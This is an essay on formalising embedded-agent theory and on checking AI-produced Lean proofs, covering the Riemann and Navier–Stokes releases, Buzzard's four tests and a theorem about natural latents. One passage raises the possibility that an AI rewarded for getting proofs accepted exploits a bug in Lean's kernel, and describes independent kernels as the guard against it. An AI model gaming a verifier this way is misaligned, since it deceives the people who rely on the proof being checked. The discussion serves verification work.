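Another line of work keeps AIXI's way of choosing actions but tries to include worlds that contain agents like AIXI among its hypotheses. The original AIXI can't do this, because its hypotheses are all programs that a computer can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute. If two AIXIs meet, neither one's hypotheses include the other. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem.

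The most developed solution uses reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Unlike an ordinary oracle, a reflective oracle can answer every question about programs that consult it, because it answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. Agents with access to such an oracle can include one another, and themselves, among their hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses this framework and a new variant, the reflective universal inductor, to solve the grain of truth problem for agents that are also uncertain about their own policy.

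In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a program can approximate it ever more closely. They say its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. That assumption leaves out much of what makes an embedded agent different, since a real one is always smaller than its world.

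Wyeth and Hutter also examine the simplest way of embedding AIXI, which is to let it predict its own actions together with its observations, as if one program produced both. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. Suppose the world repeats the agent's last action back to it. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions the agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule, even though it has always held. But they choose those sequences to be as unhelpful as possible, and the agent might never produce them. Rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn to predict any deterministic computable world, whatever actions it takes. We don't yet know whether the simple version behaves well in practice, so researchers may have dismissed it too early.

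None of these proposals has become the accepted definition of an embedded agent. GreaterWrong's *Agent Foundations*, an index of online posts, lists work from 2025 and early 2026 on several rival approaches, including infra-Bayesianism (Vanessa Kosoy's theory of agents that hold a set of probability distributions and prepare for the worst one) and further variants of AIXI.

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described the model that takes embedding most literally. Its agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world. To Wyeth and Hutter, the model seems to capture every problem of embedding, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. In Carnap's terms, it gives up fruitfulness to gain similarity.

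## Lean-checked proofs and the statements they prove

People would still argue over the definition used in a Lean proof about embedded agents. Definitions are rarely disputed in established mathematics, so the remaining question is statement fidelity, or whether the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. Several results from 2026 show how mathematicians check this.

### One line out of 17 million

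On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that both the theorem's statement and its proof were correct.

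They could do this so quickly because the kernel checks the proof, however long it is. People had to check only that the theorem's statement is the Riemann hypothesis, and that takes one line. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever this sum converges, and which mathematicians extend to every other complex number except 1. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, already contained the statement:

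For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition from the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis in turn to see what it was for. Without the condition excluding negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0. Another condition is s ≠ 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's ζ(1) is about −0.977, partly because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. The formal statement David Loeffler first announced lacked this condition, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If Mathlib's ζ(1) had been 0, that statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib now includes a proof that ζ(1) isn't 0, so the condition is redundant.

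The line also depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ and the definitions it builds on. Experts had vetted these before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the statement. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which is some evidence that its definitions are correct.

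Alpöge's release also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. These statements were new, so their meaning had to be checked separately. They cover zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Some of the functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0, so changing the lower bound from "<" to "≤" would make the statement false. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains why all five Lean theorems in the release have the intended meaning and includes his own computer checks.

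On 25 November, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines. The proof had shrunk by a factor of more than 200, but the file of statements was identical. However, the two versions use different editions of Mathlib, and some lower-level definitions differ. In principle, the same text can state different theorems in different editions of a library. According to Artificial Wasteland, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland compared the two versions and noted that nobody had formally checked that they were equivalent.

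### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page paper and Lean code for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that solutions can "blow up", meaning that after a finite time the flow becomes infinitely fast somewhere. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and that the Lean version took another 17.

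Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. They ask whether it also confirms the argument in the paper, and conclude that it doesn't, because the two proofs differ. They give two examples:

- **Equation 8.19** bounds a function's first m derivatives in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The written argument adds up terms that shrink like 1/|k|³ over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies k. The Lean proof makes them shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which takes one more derivative.
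- **Equation 10.19** helps to show that two solutions of the same problem have the same velocity. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof uses different inequalities.

Neither example shows a mistake in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim to have found one. In the first example, both sums converge, since any power above 2 is enough in two dimensions. But anyone who uses equation 8.19 as printed can't cite the Lean code for it.

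Such mismatches arise because an AI can keep revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel never compares the result with the paper. Bastounis and colleagues show this with a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct factorization when asked to write this argument in Lean, and the code compiled. A reader who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original proof was sound.

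OpenAI says only that its repository contains "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper, which need not include every intermediate estimate. The Riemann proof had no accompanying paper, so this kind of mismatch could not arise.

Some mathematicians objected instead to the contrived external force on which OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof relies. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem, written by Charles Fefferman in 2000, has an option that allows such a force to act on the fluid. But Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre as saying that "the most important problem is unsolved". Three other mathematicians then proved that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. Everyone agreed on the equations, but the official wording did not capture the question most experts cared about. This is a failure of definitional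 adequacy, and comparing the Lean code more closely with the official problem would not have revealed it.

### How hard faithful translation is

To prove a general result, Bastounis and colleagues also imagine a textbook that picks one polynomial p from a long list and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. If k is at least 9, no program can decide whether one exists for every polynomial, even with access to a device that solves the halting problem (predicting whether any given program will stop). They also construct more elaborate definitions for which the question is harder still, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

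Suppose the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution, so the number the book defines does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set, so a translation that uses it gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof. A similar convention gives ζ a value at 1, and Mathlib's contributors had to prove that it did no harm.

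Bastounis and colleagues summarise their result by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", but it applies only to a translator that must handle every text in an infinite family, each time either translating it faithfully or correctly refusing. The result does not cover a translator that may also answer "I don't know", or one that adds "if such an n exists" to the theorem, although that addition makes the translation weaker than the original. It also gives no reason to doubt a particular translation that people have read, such as the one-line Riemann hypothesis.

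### Buzzard's four tests

Buzzard published four tests for AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before the Riemann proof appeared. He was responding to OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, just under half of which included Lean code. A sign error has since led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that lacked Lean code.

Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the written one. His example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, but it has no correct proof.

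An expert can spot this in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the definitions its statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because leaving a group out or defining it wrongly would usually make the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence against an error that makes the theorem easier to prove. If the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on a list, adding unnecessary groups to the list does not make it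 false.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases states the paper's main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that it does.

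The second test is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He made no claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the code compiled.

Third, the code must prove the statement that people have read. In a library of millions of lines, a theorem could have the right name but a different meaning. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore put the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the statement in that file.

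The last test is whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let the kernel accept a proof of something false. Buzzard mentions the argument that there could be others, and that an AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted might exploit one. Rechecking the proof with independently written kernels guards against this, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one such kernel accepted the whole Riemann proof in 28 minutes. Another took just over three minutes and comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a proof of a false statement.

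The Riemann proof passed all four tests. Buzzard noted that nobody had yet applied all of them to many of OpenAI's papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

A proof can pass Lean's checks without being understandable. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of AI that reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions but does not prove any of them outright. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority. He argues that mathematicians still need to convince themselves.

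### How often AI translations are faithful

Experts can't read every statement that AI systems produce, so researchers have begun to measure how often the translations are right. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Sage*, tested a system that translates competition problems into Lean statements. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, tested one that translates research-level theorems together with their proofs. An item counts as a success if at least one of four attempts is faithful:

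| Test items | Comparison | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH competition problems | Earlier translation model | 42.0% |
| | Sage | 73.3% |
| 175 International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Earlier translation model | 19.4% |
| | Sage | 87.4% |
| 771 theorems with proofs and no public Lean version | AIProver's base model | 15.7% |
| | AIProver alone | 36.7% |
| | Claude Code alone | 41.9% |
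| | Claude Code with AIProver | 79.8% |

These rates overstate how well the systems perform, because someone with four translations still has to work out which one is faithful. In AIProver's tests, Lean checks that the code compiles and the proof is complete, but a separate judge has to compare its meaning with the original. Jana and colleagues add that there is not yet a reliable automatic way to check whether a Lean proof follows the written one. They also cite ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level examples. The best agent's statements compiled 61.8% of the time but matched the original only 11.2% of the time, so fewer than one in five of the statements that compiled were faithful.

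Competition problems pose another difficulty because many ask for an answer, which the Lean theorem has to state. Hirtz and colleagues found that single-step translation systems inserted an unverified answer 70.9% of the time, compared with 2.7% for Sage.

The system that judges whether a translation is faithful matters as much as the one that produces it. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had used AI to translate 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who read the results. Meta had reported translating 56% of the target statements in one book, but a user who went through them found none that were accurate. Another found that the algebraic geometry translation had succeeded only on results already in Mathlib.

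### Finding the definitions to read

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that maps a Lean project and picks out the definitions that can affect a chosen theorem's meaning, so that people judging faithfulness can see which parts of the code matter. The tool starts from the theorem's statement, adds every definition the statement mentions, then everything those definitions use, and so on. It leaves out anything that appears only in the proof of a theorem, because the kernel checks proofs. It always includes axioms and treats Mathlib as trustworthy.

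In one project, a theorem about Fourier series depends on 1,963 items, and the tool reduces these to 5. For a theorem about Brownian motion, it reduces 227 items to 14. The reader then checks the remaining items for errors such as a missing hypothesis or a number of the wrong type. If someone translates "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the type of number, Lean may use natural numbers, round the division down and prove that 3/2 = 1.

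The reduction is much smaller where a project consists mostly of definitions. In a project on cryptographic signatures, the tool removed only 27% of the items on average, and for one theorem it removed one of nine. Yanahama and Sannai count items, not reading time, so even a short list could take a long time to check.

Work in agent foundations is likely to resemble the cryptography project, because its papers introduce so many new definitions. A tool like this could list the 19 or so definitions that one critic counted in Turner and colleagues' paper on power-seeking. A reader could then check the Lean version of POWER against the formula in the paper, as they can check a definition of Brownian motion against a textbook. But this would not show whether the formula is a good account of power.

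## A theorem about natural latents proved by AI

AI systems have also proved a theorem in agent foundations. It concerns natural latents, which the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell propose as a formal account of the concepts that different minds would share. The two researchers announced a proof in August 2025, but it contained an error. A year later Lorell published a new proof, which he had produced in Lean with frontier AI models.

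### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable is part of a model that helps explain the observations but is not one of them. Suppose two tickets to the same play each show the play's title and a random raffle number. The title is a natural latent over the two tickets because it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that once you know the title, you can learn nothing more about one ticket from the other. Redundancy means that you can read the title off either ticket alone.

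Some other variables meet only one of the two conditions. "Everything printed on the first ticket" mediates but isn't redundant, because the second ticket doesn't reveal the first ticket's raffle number. A constant is trivially redundant because its value is the same whatever the tickets show, but knowing it leaves the tickets correlated through their shared title.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives temperature as a physical example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, any large chunk reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are independent. The main theorem is about translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may use different latent variables, both of which mediate. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

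The ticket example shows why. Any latent that Bob uses has to account for what the tickets have in common, so it must contain the title. In the other direction, Bob might use the whole of either ticket as his latent, so Alice's latent has to be readable from either ticket alone. Wentworth and Lorell hope that results like this could eventually guarantee that people can translate an AI's concepts into their own.

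### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The title is a deterministic natural latent, because each ticket fixes its value. A stochastic natural latent meets a weaker redundancy condition, which is that once you have seen one ticket, seeing the other adds no information about the latent. If you toss a coin in private and add the result to the title, the title and toss together are still a stochastic natural latent, but you can't learn the toss from either ticket. Here you can drop the toss and keep the title, which is deterministic. This is harder when the conditions hold only approximately, as they do in most real systems.

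For two observations X and Y and a latent Λ, the errors are as follows:

Stochastic: I(X; Y | Λ), I(Λ; Y | X) and I(Λ; X | Y)

Deterministic: I(X; Y | Λ), H(Λ | X) and H(Λ | Y)

H(Λ | X) is the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain once X is known. I(Λ; Y | X) is how many of those bits learning Y would remove, so it can't be larger than H(Λ | X). The first error in each list is the mediation error, which is how much information X and Y still share once Λ is known.

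Suppose two witnesses each report the result of a hidden coin toss, and each is independently wrong 6% of the time. The toss mediates perfectly, but neither report settles it. These are the errors in bits:

| Latent | Kind of error | Mediation | Redundancy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden toss | Stochastic | 0 | 0.18 + 0.18 | 0.36 |
| A constant | Deterministic | 0.49 | 0 + 0 | 0.49 |
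| The first report | Deterministic | 0 | 0 + 0.51 | 0.51 |

The constant is the best deterministic latent here, and its total is about 1.4 times that of the hidden toss. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, there is also a deterministic one whose error is larger by at most a fixed factor. Deterministic latents are easier to work with, and *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that they are approximately unique. But without the conjecture, a theory restricted to them might leave out most realistic cases.

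A biased coin illustrates the difficulty. If someone tosses it in two batches of 200, the exact bias mediates between the batches, but neither batch is enough to determine the bias's later digits. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover but worse at mediating. The conjecture implies that an acceptable compromise always exists.

### The proof that failed

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the theorem, and four months later they published their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected nearly all their later research on natural latents to build on it. They also rewrote an earlier paper, *Natural Latents*, around deterministic latents, and the post introducing the new version cites the theorem in explaining the change.

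The proof began by resampling the latent. In the example, this means replacing the hidden toss with a random guess based only on the first report. Once the first report is known, the second adds no information about the guess, so one redundancy error is zero. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell had argued that the other redundancy error grows by a factor of at most 9. They shrank all the errors towards zero, where the usual measure of error behaves like a squared distance. They then split the distance they needed to bound into three steps of at most √ε each, so the total is at most 3√ε and its square is at most 9ε.

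Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, worked through this argument with Alfred Harwood in a project for the research group Dovetail, and in October 2025 he reported that the shrinking step fails. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.4 under one distribution and 0.1 under another. Dividing both by 1,000 makes the difference tiny, but the first is still four times the second, and the approximation works only when the ratio is close to 1. Gillen and Harwood had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and soon had another in which it grew without limit.

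Both pairs of researchers at first mistook such counterexamples for rounding errors. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar ones before publishing, and one of the two critics spent a full day looking for a bug in his code. Once convinced, Wentworth and Lorell estimated a probability above 80% that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The translation theorem was unaffected, since its proof doesn't use the conjecture, but Wentworth and Lorell could no longer be sure that deterministic latents are general enough.

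Lorell soon proved that resampling does work with a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. He wasn't sure whether to adopt it everywhere. Doing so would have changed which variables count as approximately natural, so the repair would have changed the definition as well as the proof.

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) kept the original measure and looked for counterexamples to the whole conjecture. The worst ratio they found was about 1.82. They had nearly proved the special case where X and Y each have two equally likely values, but had no promising approach to the other cases.

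One of their ideas used the constant and the copied observation from the table. Harwood had shown in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that these two latents are always available and often close to the best deterministic choice. The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent's error were at least some fixed fraction of the smaller of these two errors. A reader refuted this bound with an example like the tickets, where the title has no error, but a constant ignores the title and a copied ticket includes an irrelevant raffle number. Harwood and Gillen thought an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

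### Lorell's Lean proof

It took seven months. Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of using frontier models to write and prove statements in Lean, and announced the result in August 2026. The theorem covers any two observations with finitely many possible values. For any latent Λ, there is a deterministic function Γ of the observations such that

total deterministic error of Γ ≤ 1771 × total stochastic error of Λ

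Lorell did not try to explain where 1771 comes from, and he left out a written version of the proof because he considered it unfit for human readers.

The best check on the statement came from a researcher who had formalised the same conjecture earlier, without AI. This researcher wrote a little code to connect Lorell's proof to the older statement, then ran the result through comparator, the tool that Lean's leaderboard for AI formalisation uses to decide which solutions to accept. As a result, nobody had to trust an AI's account of what the theorem means. Another reader checked the top-level statement and the definitions it depends on, and found them correct.

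Without Lean, it would have been hard to tell this proof from a failed one. Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Fable to prove the conjecture. Fable produced an argument for a similar result with a large constant, but when the researcher asked it to formalise the argument, it found and patched flaws dozens of times. The researcher gave up after another week, unsure how much of the argument was valid.

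Other people, also using AI, lowered the constant to 698, then 517, then 96. A later Lean proof that combines several contributors' work brings it below 7. Lorell had expected the true value to be about 1.84, but contributors found distributions that need a constant of at least 1.94, then 1.96, then more than 2. The last bound relies on exact computer arithmetic instead of Lean. For binary variables, a separate Lean proof gives a factor of 2.

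The size of the constant determines whether the theorem is useful in practice. The constant latent has error I(X; Y) and a copy of X has error H(X | Y). These errors add up to H(X), the total uncertainty about X, so one of the two is at most half of H(X). If X is a single bit, a constant of 1771 improves on this simple guarantee only when the total stochastic error is below about 0.0003 bits. A constant of 7 improves on it below about 0.07 bits, and neither constant helps with the two witnesses.

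### Two neighbouring statements

One contributor disliked adding the errors and preferred a version in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. This version would let only the redundancy errors grow by a constant factor. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to it.

In the witness example, it amounts to a latent that shows the first report 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is just under 0.49 bits, and its redundancy errors total about 0.005 bits. A constant has a very slightly larger mediation error, so this version excludes it. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.51 bits, about 100 times as much. Showing the report less often makes this ratio arbitrarily large. The contributor accepted that this version was false and began work on a weaker one. The counterexample doesn't affect Lorell's theorem,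 because the constant's total error is almost the same as the mostly blank latent's.

The same contributor used GPT-5.6 to extend Lorell's theorem to any number of observations, and was happy with the formal statement after reading it. A question about how the statement measured errors then led the contributor to notice that it gave a bound for weak natural latents, when the contributor had meant strong ones. A weak natural latent can be recovered from all the observations but one, and a strong natural latent from any single observation. For example, a password that any two of three people can reconstruct together, but none can reconstruct alone, is redundant only in the weak sense. With two observations the definitions coincide, because leaving one out leaves exactly one, so Lorell's original theorem could not have revealed the difference. The contributor has since added Lean proofs for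 both kinds and for the cases in between.

This was a failure of statement fidelity, and even the person who had chosen what to prove did not catch it when reading.

### What the participants gained

The theorem restores the 2025 plan to work mainly with deterministic latents. Wentworth and Lorell had noted that stochastic latents are fairly easy to find in data by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The theorem guarantees that a deterministic latent exists in such cases, with an error at most a few times larger. Lorell would like a constructive proof, which would show how to find the deterministic latent.

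Nobody reports having learned why the theorem is true. One reader asked whether the difficulty came from a missing theory or an unnatural conjecture, and was told that nobody knew yet. Participants hoped a proof with a smaller constant would be more informative. One argued that if the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on steps that reveal little about the problem. Another promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant. The proof of the bound below 7 comes with a written outline linked to the Lean code, so it may now be possible to understand one.

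The contributor who extended the theorem to more observations enjoyed the challenge but didn't think the problem was particularly important to the research programme. That judgement seems right if the programme's main uncertainty is whether its definitions describe concepts at all.

### Whether natural latents are concepts

Lorell's theorem connects two formal definitions, so it gives no reason to accept either one as an account of concepts. To argue that concepts are natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell instead point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks contain representations people can interpret, and that researchers can merge parts of different networks. This is good evidence that minds converge on similar concepts, but weaker evidence that those concepts are natural latents, because people and AI systems might also converge by learning from similar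 data in similar ways.

The translation theorem doesn't close this gap. Only a natural latent is certain to be translatable for every possible Bob, including one whose only "concept" is the entire first ticket. An AI trained on human writing is much less arbitrary than that, and might share many concepts with us that don't meet the definition.

The definition also depends on how someone divides the world into parts. Suppose X is both titles and Y is both raffle numbers, instead of one ticket each. X and Y are now independent, so the only natural latent is a constant, which carries no information about the play. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that Alice and Bob agree on some way of splitting up what they observe. For distant chunks of gas, the split is obvious. *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* includes an earlier account of abstraction as redundant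 information, illustrated with genomes. If you repeatedly discard one genome from a collection and generate a replacement based on the others, whatever nearly all of them share survives. The same procedure would preserve what pencils have in common, but someone would first have to pick out which objects are pencils.

Wentworth and Lorell also give the example of a bike's colour in a photograph, which they say you can work out from any small patch. But you can't work it out from a patch that shows only a tyre. The colour is redundant in the weak sense, since you can still work it out if any one patch is missing, but not in the strong sense that their paper uses. An approximate definition can allow for a few patches like the tyre if it averages the error over all patches, but the paper's version limits the error for each patch separately.

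A reader of the 2025 proof suggested a more everyday case, in which a room's temperature explains both a foggy mirror and goosebumps. One of the proof's authors agreed that it was a good example and said the deterministic latent would probably be just whether the room is at a temperature that fogs the mirror. Another reader added that this works only if goosebumps appear at about the same temperatures. So the latent the theorem guarantees is a crude, two-valued version of the concept people would use. With richer observations, such as two thermometers, it would come closer to temperature.

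Statistical concepts raise a similar problem. As one reader observed, nobody could infer the average differences between men and women from meeting one man and one woman. A theory of natural latents can handle such differences by treating two large groups as the observations, much as it uses long batches of tosses to reveal a coin's bias. But the modeller again has to choose the observations.

A more technical criticism concerns a second conjecture, that any two observations have a largest redundant variable, which contains all the information in every other redundant variable. A critic noted that this resembles Gács–Körner common information, an older measure of what two variables share, and that information theorists had long failed to find a satisfactory general definition of redundancy. The reply was that the conjecture requires less than a general definition, because it covers only information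 that some redundant variable can capture.

The critic then sketched a counterexample, without a full proof. Suppose the two witnesses report on 1,000 separate tosses, and the definition allows an error of 0.51 bits. Any single report by the first witness counts as redundant. A variable containing all 1,000 reports has an error of about 510 bits, well over the limit, but dropping most of the reports loses information that the variable was supposed to include. The critic suggested letting the permitted error grow with the amount of shared information, which would change the definition again.

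Some readers doubted the programme's progress. A reviewer of the earlier work called it a fun perspective that had been of little practical value so far. Another reader, congratulating Wentworth and Lorell on the 2025 proof, admitted that their recent results had seemed to strengthen the foundations without advancing the core ideas, and welcomed the new theorem as a sign that deeper progress was possible. Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in the proof within two months.

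Wentworth and Lorell's own answer is to compare the mathematics with ordinary physical systems. In *The Plan*, their 2025 progress update, they argue that if abstraction is natural, studying such systems should show whether the theory is on the right track. They also expect human understanding to remain the main bottleneck even if AI takes over some of the research, because people will still need to tell real progress from slop.

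## How definitions are tested without proof

Computability is the best evidence that a formal definition can be checked against an informal concept. In 1936, mathematicians had several definitions of a computable function and no agreed way to prove that any of them was right. By 1948, Alan Turing reported that logicians had agreed on a definition.

### Computability

Informally, a function is computable if there is an effective method for finding its values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a method consists of finitely many exact instructions, and a person who follows them without error gets the answer in finitely many steps. The person needs no insight or ingenuity, and no tools other than paper and pencil. Long multiplication is an effective method. The description is informal because it doesn't say what counts as insight.

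Alonzo Church proposed two formal definitions of the functions for which there is an effective method. One was the recursive functions, which are defined by equations of a certain kind, and the other was the λ-definable functions, which a person can calculate by repeated substitution. Turing independently proposed the functions that a Turing machine can compute. This imaginary machine follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time. Church, Kleene and Turing proved that the three definitions describe the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is that these include every function for which there is an effective method. It is easy to show that each of them has an effective method, since a person can follow a machine's table by rote.

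Later definitions by Emil Post, Andrey Markov and others defined the same functions. This agreement is impressive because the definitions look so different, but they could all be wrong in the same way. The logician Georg Kreisel asked, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?"

An earlier definition of computability had already failed. In 1923, Thoralf Skolem introduced the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. People thought for some time that these were all the computable functions, as Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) recount in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*. But in 1928, Wilhelm Ackermann described a computable function that isn't primitive recursive.

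A short argument shows that some function a person can calculate is not primitive recursive. Let f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on be a list of the primitive recursive functions of one number, ordered by their definitions, and let d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. A person can calculate d(n) by finding the nth definition on the list and applying it to n. But d is not on the list, because it differs from each fₙ at n. In *Squeezing arguments*, Smith (2010) points to this kind of argument as a genuine proof about an informal concept.

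The same argument doesn't refute Turing's definition. As Shapiro (2025) explains in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, the complete list of Turing machines includes some that give no output for some inputs. If d is the kth function on that list, then any output d(k) would have to equal d(k) + 1, so the kth machine runs forever when given k.

Turing's main argument for his thesis starts from what he took to be the essential features of a person calculating. The person can tell apart only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares of paper at once, and shift their view only a limited distance at a time. What they do next depends on the symbols in view and their state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. Each simple step changes at most one symbol.

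Suppose a person has 20 possible states of mind and sees two squares at a time, each holding one of 11 symbols (ten digits and a blank). A table with 11² × 20 = 2,420 rows then covers every situation the person can face, and a machine can follow it. An ordinary Turing machine, which sees one square at a time, can do the same work in more steps.

This argument shows that if Turing's list of features is right, a Turing machine can do anything a person can do by rote. Whether the list is right is a matter of judgement, and Turing described all possible arguments for the thesis as "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Kurt Gödel had thought Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and found Turing's analysis convincing, but he later objected that the mind is constantly developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit. Others have asked whether every calculation on a flat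 sheet of paper carries over to a one-dimensional tape.

In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla (2016) accepts Church's thesis but denies that Turing's work analyses the concept of computability. A Turing machine handles symbols, so someone has to say which symbols stand for which numbers. Suppose the notation for n ends in 1 if the nth Turing machine eventually stops and in 0 if it doesn't. A Turing machine could then solve the halting problem by reading the last digit, although no Turing machine can solve it in ordinary notation. To exclude such notations, we have to require that the link between symbols and numbers be computable, which makes the analysis circular.

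### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Kreisel thought that people could sometimes prove that a definition fits an informal concept. He called his method informal rigour. Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, describe it as reflecting on a concept until some principles about it are evident, then combining those principles with mathematical theorems. His best-known example traps an informal concept I between two formal ones, S and N:

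1. Everything that is S is I.
2. Everything that is I is N.
3. Everything that is N is S.

The first two steps need informal arguments, and the third is a theorem. Together they imply that S, I and N apply to exactly the same things. The third step is crucial because the first two alone can leave some cases undecided. Smith observes that any man over seven feet is tall and any tall man is over five feet, but "tall" is still vague for heights between five and seven feet.

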